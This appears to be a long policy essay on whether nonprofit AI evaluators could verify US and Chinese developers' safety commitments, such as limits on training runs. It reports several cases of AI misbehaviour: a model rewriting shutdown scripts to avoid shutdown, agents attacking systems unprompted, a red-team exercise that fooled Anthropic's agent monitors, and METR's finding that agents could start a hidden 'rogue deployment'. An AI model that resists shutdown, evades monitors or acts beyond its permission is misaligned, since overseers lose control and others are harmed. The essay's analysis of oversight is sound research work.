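# Nonprofit AI evaluators as attestors for rival developers in the United States and China

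## What an attestor does and who the nonprofit evaluators are

An attestor is a body that inspects an AI developer and tells others whether the developer is keeping a stated promise, without revealing the secrets it saw. Financial auditors do similar work every year when they read a company's private books and publish an opinion on them. The idea has drawn attention in AI because the leading developers are in two rival countries, the United States and China. Companies on each side might accept limits on their riskiest work if they could be sure that the other side had accepted the same limits, but neither side can see into the other's laboratories or wants to open its own.

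A few small independent organisations already test frontier models, the most capable current AI systems. The best known is METR, an American nonprofit with a few dozen staff that has also worked inside the developer Anthropic. People disagree about whether a group like this could vouch for a Chinese company to an American one, and vice versa. Some would give the job to one shared nonprofit, some would have one evaluator in each country, and others think only governments could do it.

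The two governments have begun to talk about AI, though so far not about inspecting developers. After President Trump visited China in May 2026, a Chinese spokesperson announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The dialogue was expected to end a two-year freeze in direct talks on AI safety, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. In September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official wording from both capitals. Both texts provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and for a channel to communicate about incidents.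 The American text uses "SI", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese one uses "AI". Neither passage gives anyone the task of checking what a developer does. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported, but no written statement from the talks contained that agreement.

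### A promise between two rivals

Suppose that an American and a Chinese developer each promise the other not to start any training run above a set size until an outside reviewer has finished examining the plan and its safeguards. A training run is the long computation that produces a model, and engineers can state its size as a number of arithmetic operations. This promise is a commitment in a strict sense because an informed observer could tell whether the developer had kept it, which would not be true of a promise to "develop AI responsibly."

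To report that a developer kept this promise, an attestor must establish which runs exceeded the threshold, that a review ended before each of them started, and that the reviewer was a real outsider who saw what the promise required. Dated documents and a few interviews would do much to establish the last two. The list of runs is much harder to verify, because the attestor has to rule out runs missing from it. A developer that meant to cheat would have little reason to forge a review, since it could instead hide a run from the attestor, split one large run into several that each stay under the threshold, or rent computers through another company. An attestor who sees only what the developer chooses to present can confirm that every run on the list was reviewed, but not that the list is complete.

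The same list is also a valuable secret, because a competitor would learn a good deal about a company's research plans and spare computing power from the dates and sizes of its largest runs. So the attestor has to study records that the rival would want to see, and then pass on little more than a sentence about them.

### Testing, auditing, verifying and certifying

People use "evaluation" and "audit" loosely for several different activities, and most of what the nonprofit evaluators have published so far is testing. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) is a good example. Concordia, which has offices in Beijing and Singapore, sent tasks to a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek through its programming interface and recorded the output, without access to the model's internals. The tests covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation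 and loss of control. The model avoided being shut down by rewriting shutdown scripts in 40 percent of the relevant cases without added guardrails and in 12 percent with them. Concordia AI also warned that the model often showed signs of detecting that it was being tested, which makes some of these results hard to interpret.

That is useful knowledge about a model, but it doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the training run in advance, and the run is over by the time there is a finished model to test. Apollo Research, an evaluator with roots in London, similarly argues that testing only the final version could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development. It proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the developer with nearly the same access as employees.

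An audit covers the company as well as the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the fullest account of what that would involve, defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party. The purpose is to give assurance that the organisation's information is accurate, that it meets the relevant standards, or both. Under this proposal, auditors would study how a company secures its systems, uses unreleased models internally and makes safety decisions, with access to staff interviews and to records of how it allocates computing power.

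Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks and uses limited private information, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, a summary published by the education company DeepLearning.AI. The next level takes months, and the two highest take years. Only at the fourth level could auditors rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the first level and consider the top two not yet feasible. Current audits therefore can't rule out the deliberate deception that rivals fear from each other.

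Verification is narrower. The same paper defines it as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and its example, a figure for training compute, is close to the promise described above. An attestor does verification in this sense. An attestor who only has to account for large training runs can leave most of the company's business alone. This narrower scope probably reduces the cost of the work more than it reduces the access required, though, because traces of a hidden run could be anywhere in the company's computing systems.

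An attestor's report does not certify that a model meets a safety standard and is fit for use. A developer could commission the promised review, receive a damning one, ignore it and train a dangerous model without breaking the promise as written. If the two companies want the reviewer's objections to stop a training run, they have to write that into the commitment, and the attestor would then have to check that too.

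### The candidates

Seven organisations come up most readily as possible attestors or as sources of the people and methods that one would need.

| Organisation | Legal form | Seat | Rough size | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Berkeley, California | 32 technical and operations staff, plus leadership and policy staff | Tests what AI agents can do unaided; reviews developers' risk assessments |
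| SecureBio | Founded as a nonprofit | Cambridge, Massachusetts | – | Tests whether models could help someone cause biological harm |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation since 2026 | London, with an office in San Francisco | About 37 staff | Tests for covert misbehaviour by models; builds monitoring products |
| Transluce | Founded as a nonprofit | San Francisco Bay Area | – | Builds tools for studying the behaviour and inner workings of models |
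| AVERI | Nonprofit | United States | At least 5 staff | Develops standards for audits; performs none itself |
| Fangcun AI | Calls itself an independent third-party organisation | Beijing | – | Tests how AI agents behave |
| Concordia AI | Social enterprise | Beijing and Singapore | At least 5 staff | Tests models, monitors risks, consults and advises on policy |

Strictly speaking, a nonprofit evaluator has no owners or shareholders, and fewer organizations in the table fit that definition than the term's common use suggests. METR clearly qualifies because it describes itself as a nonprofit and relies on donations. AVERI also qualifies, but it leaves the auditing to others. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy at OpenAI, founded it to promote audits and help set standards for them.

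Apollo Research no longer belongs on the list. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, the charity that had given it a legal home, and becoming a public benefit corporation, an American type of company that has shareholders but also writes a public purpose into its charter. Apollo said that demand for its tests was rising and that it expected to struggle to meet it as a nonprofit. It took money from investors and set up a team to sell tools for monitoring AI agents, starting with companies at the frontier of building or using such agents. To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved one seat on its three-person board, and a second once the board grows to six, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first. These safeguards may work well, but Apollo now has investors, and the natural customers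 for its product include the firms it would inspect. Brundage and colleagues expect for-profit as well as nonprofit auditors, so the change need not disqualify Apollo from attesting, but any argument that relies on an evaluator having no owners no longer applies to it.

The legal status of the two Beijing organisations is less clear. GovAI's *Brian Tse*, a profile of Concordia's founder, calls Concordia a social enterprise, which describes its purpose but not whether it has owners. Fangcun AI, which tested another DeepSeek model in October, describes itself as an independent third party whose core members come from Tsinghua University, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). That description could also fit several legal forms.

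### What both sides would require

Legal form matters less to a suspicious rival than four practical conditions: competence, confidentiality, independence and permission to enter.

A competent attestor for the training promise can read a developer's computing records and notice what is missing. The organisations in the table that test models all have technical skill, but finding a hidden training run in a company's accounts takes different skills from finding a dangerous capability in a model. Brundage and colleagues expect that single organisations will often lack the necessary breadth, and suggest subcontracting or consortia. An attestor would probably want someone who has run a large computing cluster, and perhaps a forensic accountant.

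The developers will also insist on confidentiality. Brundage and colleagues suggest a method used in other fields, in which only part of the inspecting team sees the most sensitive material, on the developer's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest having AI systems summarise or analyse records too sensitive to share directly. The same concern exists in China. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, urges Chinese, American and other scientists to work out how independent checks could proceed without exposing model weights (a model's trained parameters) or trade secrets. If an attestor can reveal less about what it saw, the rival has to rely more on the attestor's reputation.

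An attestor must be independent of both developers and both states, and so far no candidate is an obvious fit. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's report, although Concordia states that the fee did not depend on the outcome and that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. Concordia's founder also sits on the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance. METR belongs to a consortium of the US standards agency NIST and to a Californian cybersecurity task force. None of this suggests that either organisation would slant a report, but the other side's government and companies have to trust that it would not, and they will view these ties with some suspicion.

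The remaining requirement is permission to enter, which has to come from the developer and, in practice, from its government. METR's published list of its model evaluations has 15 entries. Twelve are partnerships, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. METR carried out the other three without company involvement, on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. METR could test those models without anyone's consent because they are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. But the download doesn't include a record of how or when the developer trained the model.

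### What a report of compliance is worth

How much should a good report change a rival's mind? Take a Chinese developer that thinks there is a 0.6 probability that its American counterpart is keeping the training promise. An attestor then reports compliance. If the American company really is complying, suppose the chance of such a report is 95 percent, with the remainder left for lost records and misunderstandings. If it is cheating, suppose there is still a 30 percent chance of a good report, because the attestor missed the hidden run or chose to overlook it. A report of compliance on a developer that is in breach is a false assurance. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

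$$P(\text{complies} \mid \text{good report}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.95}{0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.30} = \frac{0.57}{0.69} \approx 0.83$$

The report has raised the Chinese developer's confidence from 0.6 to about 0.83. If the developer trusted the attestor less and put the chance of false assurance at 70 percent, the second term in the denominator would grow from 0.12 to 0.28, and the result would fall to 0.57 / 0.85, or about 0.67. An inspection that may have taken months would then have raised the developer's confidence by seven percentage points.

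The numbers are illustrative. Each side makes its own estimate, so the same report can be strong evidence to a reader in San Francisco and weak evidence to one in Hangzhou. Better access and more skill make it harder to hide a run, so they should lower every reader's estimate of false assurance, though only slightly if the reader suspects that the attestor is covering for its own country.

A reader who again starts with a 0.6 belief in compliance, and wants to be 95 percent sure after one good report, has to believe that the chance of false assurance is below about 7.5 percent. The chance of false assurance matters less when the attestor reports a breach. If the reader still thinks the attestor would rarely accuse an innocent company, a reported breach lowers belief in compliance from 0.6 to about 0.10 when the assumed chance of false assurance is 30 percent, and to 0.20 when it is 70 percent.

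Repeating an inspection helps only if the errors in each report are independent, which would be hard to achieve. Two good reports with independent errors, each with a 30 percent chance of false assurance, would raise belief from 0.6 to about 0.94. But a second inspection that relied on the same records would add almost nothing, because whatever hid the run the first time would very likely hide it again.

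## The case for a shared nonprofit evaluator

Evaluators are unlikely to find a hidden training run if they test only finished models or read only what a company chooses to send. The case for a shared nonprofit therefore starts with evaluators who work inside the developers, an idea whose most prominent backer runs one of the companies they would inspect.

### Amodei's three steps

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, which sped up progress across the industry. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the software repository Hugging Face. Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with similar faults could have done catastrophic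 damage. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, not to stop training models. He also wants outside evaluators to confirm that companies have taken enough time.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators (his example is METR) ongoing access much like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. They would need government support because some of that coordination is legally difficult. Third, the United States and other democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei says the steps need not come strictly in this order. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and he asked governments to require it of the other frontier companies.

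Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable. Part of his reasoning is that although Anthropic's reports on its models and their risks run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) singles out this passage in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. A reader could check every statement in those reports and still not know what Anthropic had left out. Embedded evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model.

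An evaluator working inside the company would help a good deal in checking whether it keeps its promise to have an outsider review every training run above a set size. An evaluator who talks to engineers every day and can see the company's computing schedule might notice a run missing from the official list. A determined company could still run the project in another building or through a subsidiary, but more of its employees would have to keep the secret from an evaluator they work with.

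Amodei's precedent is banking, where regulators sometimes station supervisors among a bank's own staff. The comparison supports part of his case, since banks also hold information their competitors want, and they still compete while supervisors work on site. But a bank supervisor works for a regulator with legal powers, and the bank can't remove the supervisor at will. An evaluator from METR has no such legal backing. Amodei seems to want to close this gap, because *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) makes embedded evaluators one of five principles for a law on frontier AI.

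The arrangement is voluntary for now. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026), the evaluators at Anthropic are to have the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams and may publish their findings without its editorial control. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with them by November.

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that two of Anthropic's main competitors, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, responded favourably to the plan. Karpf is wary. He agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he asks whether the industry should police itself at all and points out that the company proposing a slower race is currently winning it. Embedded evaluators would address some of this worry because the company wouldn't employ them, and they would address more of it if someone other than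 the company chose them.

Amodei, the best-known advocate of embedded evaluators, has given them no role between the United States and China. The first step of his plan covers "each frontier AI company", which, read literally, would include DeepSeek and Alibaba, but he doesn't develop it that way. China enters the plan at the third step, where governments do the work, and he warns there that compliance will be hard to verify. Nolan reports that he would begin with agreements in everyone's interest, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. In November he wrote that the United States should pursue coordination with China on AI safety while holding the line on export controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a detailed and often critical reply, describes Amodei's treatment of China as brief and notes that it leads to requests for three American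 bills, one of them on chip security.

### Four competitors, one evaluator

Commercial rivals have already shared an evaluator. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). Each company also supplied non-public information about its models' capabilities, how its staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public report, in which it could disclose only the non-public information that the companies approved.

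METR added its own tests. Its *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. A METR researcher also spent some weeks inside Anthropic, in a collaboration that an Anthropic employee had started separately. The researcher played a misbehaving AI agent and, with modest effort, disabled or fooled the software Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. Anthropic would have caught the attempt almost at once if it had also monitored the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

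METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have protected it against a serious effort to shut it down.

For anyone looking for an attestor, the pilot's arrangement is more interesting than its finding. Four companies that compete for the same customers and researchers let METR, a small organisation, study their unreleased models during the same month. Their agreements gave them no right to approve the public report, whereas earlier arrangements had required METR to submit certain evaluation reports to the companies for approval. The companies received a draft as notice a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. The companies therefore kept control over their secrets but gave up most of their control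 over METR's conclusions, which is roughly the division an attestor needs.

No law or treaty required the companies to take part in the pilot, which ran on privately negotiated agreements. METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), describes its work structuring and negotiating those agreements. METR ran a second exercise from August to October 2026.

However, the pilot required less of the companies than attestation would. METR wrote about the industry as a whole and tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. An attestor has to report whether a named company kept its promise. A company may be much less comfortable with a verdict on itself that goes straight to a competitor than with a report that covers four companies together.

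METR writes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Any company could leave without public notice at any time before it approved the use of its information. Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR explicitly mentioned this only when it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to the main assessment. It says it made several of these choices, including allowing silent exits, partly because it needed good working relationships with the companies. METR still stands by its conclusions, and it wants future assessments to have clearer disclosure standards.

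Some of these concessions would disqualify an attestor, but the silent exit might be less serious. Someone who read METR's report couldn't tell whether a fifth company had joined and then dropped out, but a Chinese developer expecting a report on its American counterpart by a fixed date would notice if none came. The redactions are a harder problem. If a developer can remove the one fact that shows a breach, and the attestor alone decides whether to mention the removal, the rival has to trust the attestor's judgement where it most wants evidence.

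The pilot is good evidence that commercial rivalry doesn't prevent companies from sharing an evaluator, but it is almost no evidence about whether national rivalry would. All four companies were American and operate under the same national government, and none of them had to fear that an American nonprofit would pass its secrets to a foreign state.

### What the White House accord adds

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic and Musk for xAI, and the other four companies were Google, Meta, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

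The accord consists mainly of "four layers of controls and audits", most of whose wording appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026):

1. Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that the models don't break into technical systems.
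2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards.

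The accord sets no penalty for companies that ignore it and names nobody to enforce it. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves, and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time. They and the White House seem to disagree about how much the accord has settled. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

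The accord also does not define who may act as the outside auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. An auditor might also assess controls it had helped to design. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would presumably benefit from formal qualifications for assessors, but she is right about the gap. She calls for minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality reviews.

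A shared evaluator would fill part of the same gap, although Desai doesn't propose one. If all the companies used one evaluator on the same terms, readers could compare the results and no company could shop around for a lenient auditor. The argument is even stronger between the United States and China, because readers in each country have little idea how strict a given auditor in the other is.

In the accord, the American president and six companies also accept, at least on paper, that outsiders should check the companies' safety controls. An American developer that let a nonprofit evaluate it would be doing what its government has publicly endorsed. But under the accord, the outside auditor checks whether a company's own controls work. The companies made no promise to any developer abroad, and no Chinese company signed.

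### Extending the arrangement to China

METR recommends periodic outside assessment "throughout the industry", and Amodei wants embedded evaluators at every frontier company. Extending these proposals to a single evaluator for American and Chinese developers is an inference. The argument for a shared evaluator is fairly good, though most of it is also inference.

A nonprofit evaluator has no army and sells no models, so it has much less use for a developer's secrets than a government or a competing company would. A government inspector works for a state whose army and intelligence services would like to know how far the other country's best models have come. An inspector from a competing company could help that company copy what the inspector saw. METR also accepts no payment for its assessments, although developers give it access to models and free usage. Not being paid should make it somewhat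 easier for METR to deliver bad news than for an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year.

A nonprofit evaluator with no use for developers' secrets might still fail to protect them. A few dozen people who knew the computing plans of both countries' leading developers would be an obvious target for spies from either side. Either government could also pressure staff who were its citizens. And an evaluator can favour one company without a commercial motive, which is why critics bring up METR's ties to Anthropic.

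An evaluator that works on both sides needs the consent of both, which gives it a reason for honesty that a purely national one lacks. If the Chinese developer caught it covering for the American one, it would lose its access in China, and the arrangement would lose its purpose. A suspicious reader might therefore put the chance of false assurance lower for a shared evaluator than for one that answers only to the other side. In the earlier example, a fall in that chance from 70 to 30 percent would raise the reader's confidence after a good report from about 0.67 to 0.83. Nobody knows whether the effect would be that large. It would be small if the reader thought the evaluator was unlikely to be caught.

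A shared evaluator also helps when one developer's test result is supposed to change what another developer does. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that frontier developers respond to the discovery of dangerous capabilities with a coordinated pause. This works only if the other developers believe the result. A developer that has to interrupt expensive work because of a test on a competitor's model will ask who ran the test and how. It would probably accept the result more readily if the same people had tested its own models in the same way.

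The most practical argument is that a nonprofit can start without a treaty. METR began its pilot in February 2026 and published the report in May. Negotiators for the United States and China would need far longer to agree on who may inspect what, and their official dialogue on AI has so far not taken up inspection. A Chinese developer could in principle sign much the same kind of contract with METR as the four American companies did. One Cold War precedent is a 1986 agreement under which private American scientists and the Soviet Academy of Sciences monitored nuclear test sites. A Chinese developer would also have an example to follow, since DeepSeek has already commissioned a risk assessment from Concordia AI.

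The arrangement could start without a treaty, but it would still need both governments to allow it, because either could forbid its companies to take part. A government can tolerate a private contract without endorsing it, which is much easier for officials than signing an agreement with a rival. Amodei's remark that his steps can come out of order allows for this approach, although he leaves dealing with China to governments.

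It is also easy to stop working with a nonprofit. If the arrangement goes badly, a company ends a contract, and neither government has to withdraw from a treaty or explain a public failure. This makes a first attempt less risky and should make both sides more willing to try. But it also helps a developer that is cheating, because it can end the contract as soon as the evaluator gets close to finding a hidden training run.

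How much harm that does depends on what the rival concludes from a dismissal. Take the Chinese developer again, with its 0.6 belief that the American company is keeping its promise. Suppose that a company which keeps its promise would dismiss the evaluator in 5 percent of cases, because of some quarrel over money or staff, and that a company which breaks it would do so in 50 percent. After a dismissal, the Chinese developer's belief in compliance falls to

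$$P(\text{complies} \mid \text{dismissal}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.05}{0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.50} = \frac{0.03}{0.23} \approx 0.13$$

A dismissal would then be almost as alarming as a reported breach. But suppose relations between the two countries are so poor that even honest companies dismiss their evaluators in 25 percent of cases. The same calculation then gives 0.15 / 0.35, or about 0.43, and a cheating company could plausibly blame politics. Being able to dismiss an evaluator easily is attractive at the start, but it also makes a later dismissal hard to interpret.

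The two companies could write some protection into their contracts, such as a notice period during which the evaluator keeps its access and a requirement that the evaluator publicly announce that it has left. Such an announcement would not reveal trade secrets. METR allowed the opposite in its pilot, which made sense because the pilot needed volunteers, but it would make much less sense here.

The origin of the idea would give a Chinese developer another reason to hesitate. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would allow more time for safety work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI", and he supports export controls aimed at China. The developer could reasonably suspect that the evaluators named in his plan were meant to keep it behind its American rivals. A limit on large training runs would therefore be an awkward first commitment, because it might favour whoever is ahead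 when it begins.

Biological weapons, which Amodei suggests as a topic for talks between governments, could be an easier place to start. One American and one Chinese developer might each promise that the models they offer through their own services will refuse to help anyone make such weapons. The evaluator could test this largely by questioning the models, without seeing a list of training runs or learning much about either company's plans. The promise would do little about open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can try to remove its safeguards. But both companies would find out how the evaluator handles a disputed result before either had to open its computing records.

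## The case that only states can verify

A limit on large training runs would constrain a developer far more than a promise about biological weapons, so the developer would have more to gain from breaking it. A government that saw the limit as a threat to its national power might help its own developer cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the American and Chinese governments could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. It assumes that a cheating state would have physical access to its own chips, some of the best hackers in the world and potentially billions of dollars to spend on evading the checks.

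METR would face that opponent with a few dozen staff and only the access its contracts allowed. People who would leave verification to governments, or to a body that governments create, consider this mismatch decisive, and for some commitments they are probably right.

### What a few dozen people could find

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, divides verification into four checks. An inspector has to confirm that a developer has described its declared computing truthfully, that the declared work follows the rules, that known data centres are doing no undeclared work, and that there are no undeclared data centres. A cheat needs to get past only one check and will pick the weakest, so the overall chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it at that check.

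Embedded evaluators might notice a secret project on the developer's own machines, but probably not one in a data centre that the state has hidden several hundred miles away. Suppose the evaluators would catch a forbidden run 80 percent of the time on the developer's known machines but only 10 percent of the time at a secret site. A sensible cheat uses the secret site, which puts the chance of false assurance at 90 percent. For a reader who starts with a 0.6 belief in compliance, a good report then gives

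$$P(\text{complies} \mid \text{good report}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.95}{0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.90} = \frac{0.57}{0.93} \approx 0.61$$

Months of excellent work inside the developer would have moved the reader by about one percentage point.

Companies now train their largest models in a few enormous data centres because that is efficient, but Scher and Thiergart warn against assuming that a state hiding a training run would do the same. It could accept the extra cost of spreading the run over many smaller sites of, say, 5,000 chips each. They think a search for secret data centres might work if only sites with more than about 50,000 chips mattered, but for anything smaller they would rather track the chips from the factory onwards. Tracking is easier because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips. But customers already own millions of AI chips, and Scher and Thiergart know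 of no central record of where they are.

A nonprofit could not order a chip factory to show its records, and it would need many more people to count chips across two countries. It could buy satellite images, but Baker and colleagues treat these only as a supplement, since a state can build underground or inside what looks like another kind of facility.

The state might also have a military laboratory train the forbidden model without involving the developer. Evaluators embedded at the developer could then truthfully report that the company had kept its promise, but the rival would be badly mistaken about what the country was doing.

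Secret projects do need people, and people talk. Baker and colleagues see whistleblowers and staff interviews as two of the more readily available methods of verification, and they counted the contributors named in the papers on some well-known models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 0.5 percent chance of telling an inspector about a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is

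$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{287} \approx 0.76$$

With 30 people it falls to about 14 percent. A company would struggle to build a frontier model with 30 people, but a state can pick a small group for loyalty and watch them closely, so fewer people could talk and each is less likely to. Baker and colleagues also expect automation to leave fewer staff who know enough to report anything. If Amodei is right that AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors, that reduction is well under way.

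### Government inspectors or a third party

Governments can search for a secret site without asking permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work, according to Baker and colleagues. They would leave spying to national services, which have had decades of practice. An international agency with its own spies would also be a new risk to every country that let it in.

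In the example above, if intelligence raised the chance of catching a run at the secret site from 10 to 70 percent, the reader's belief after a good report would be 0.83 instead of 0.61. Nobody outside the intelligence services can say whether 70 percent is realistic, but a nonprofit has no obvious way to reach it alone.

Governments can also obtain access that a private body can't. American audit regulators, for instance, got full access to accounting firms in China only after officials of the two countries had signed an agreement. Governments can also penalize refusal. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA and an agreement that would bar countries without certified rules for frontier AI from importing the most advanced chips. This threat would be weaker against a country that can make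 its own advanced chips.

States' power to punish seems a weaker reason for excluding nonprofits than their power to spy. Baker and colleagues point out that even the IAEA mainly refers apparent violations to states, which decide what to do about them. Washington or Beijing could impose sanctions based on a nonprofit's report if it believed the report.

Even if governments are in charge, they have to choose who does the inspecting. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's nuclear weapons directly, while the IAEA acted as a third party for a much larger group of countries. Baker and colleagues see a trade-off. A developer or state under inspection may find it easier to trust that a third party isn't there to steal information or tamper with equipment. But a third party may take longer to set up, and it lacks a major power's intelligence services, though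 states could share some of what they know.

The point about speed applies more to a new international agency than to METR, which already exists and has run its pilot. But METR would still need Chinese-speaking staff, people who understand data centres and permission from two governments to work, and these could take longer to arrange than a contract.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of international security agreements, notes that agreements between two states, such as the START treaties on nuclear weapons, can avoid the deadlock that affects consensus-based bodies. But they may break down when relations do, as after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. International agencies often give extra powers or permanent seats to the states that lead in the technology. The United States and China would presumably expect the same from any agency that inspected their developers,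 which would limit its independence from them.

Baker and colleagues mention one compromise, a national verification office that hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. An American office might employ Brazilian and Swiss interviewers to question engineers at a Chinese developer. China would then have somewhat less reason to suspect that the interviewers were American spies. The office could still use American intelligence to decide whom to interview and what to ask, and it could check the answers against what it already knew.

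Under this compromise, the interviewers would still work for the American government, so China would want to know what information they took home, even if they were Brazilian. Strict limits on the questions would help, as would having a Chinese official in the room, but the official's presence would also discourage people from reporting violations. Baker and colleagues leave these problems open, since they raise the compromise only briefly and say that institutional design isn't their focus.

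### The demand for an international deal

Many of the people who build frontier models want governments involved. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement. They said that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The statement doesn't specify who should inspect whom.

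The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined the employees' request in 2026 and made 23 recommendations. IFP does not think the evidence justifies a slowdown yet, but it wants governments to have the option. It thinks managing very rapid AI progress would require a state authority that other governments, industry and the public trust. It also wants American officials to use the new dialogue with China to discuss which verification technologies each side would use and in what settings. It gives "bilateral or third-party auditing" as examples, which leaves open who would carry out the verification.

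IFP also expects intelligence agencies to play a large part if a deal comes before the technology is ready. It recommends that the NSA, the CIA and the FBI devote more effort to watching Chinese regulators, laboratory executives and leading researchers. That may well be prudent, since somebody has to look for undeclared data centres, but it also gives Chinese developers a good reason to refuse entry to American government inspectors.

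The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, makes the most demanding argument for an international deal. Amodei wrote in his second essay that the right choices could make the risks of AI very small, and that a pause would be neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies for the group that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that (about eight months, according to IFP), so the United States could not slow down for years by itself without falling behind. Lifland wants it to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

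Lifland supports his case with a forecasting model. Amodei had proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. In the group's median forecast, this would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. The 14-day version that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would delay it by about two weeks if it stayed in force throughout. Lifland acknowledges that these figures depend on uncertain assumptions, but they suggest how little he expects from measures that apply within only one country.

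If Lifland is right that the slowdown has to last for years, both governments would have to consent to it. The longer both sides held back, the more one of them could gain from a secret project, so verifiers could realistically face the well-funded cheat that Scher and Thiergart describe. Even then, government employees would not necessarily have to do all the inspecting. Lifland himself supports a legal requirement for embedded evaluators at frontier companies.

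Scholars from China, the United States and elsewhere have begun to study verification together. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, draw on past cooperation to explore what the two countries could verify and what the limits are. They too describe verification mainly as a way for countries to gain confidence in one another.

### What a nonprofit could still do

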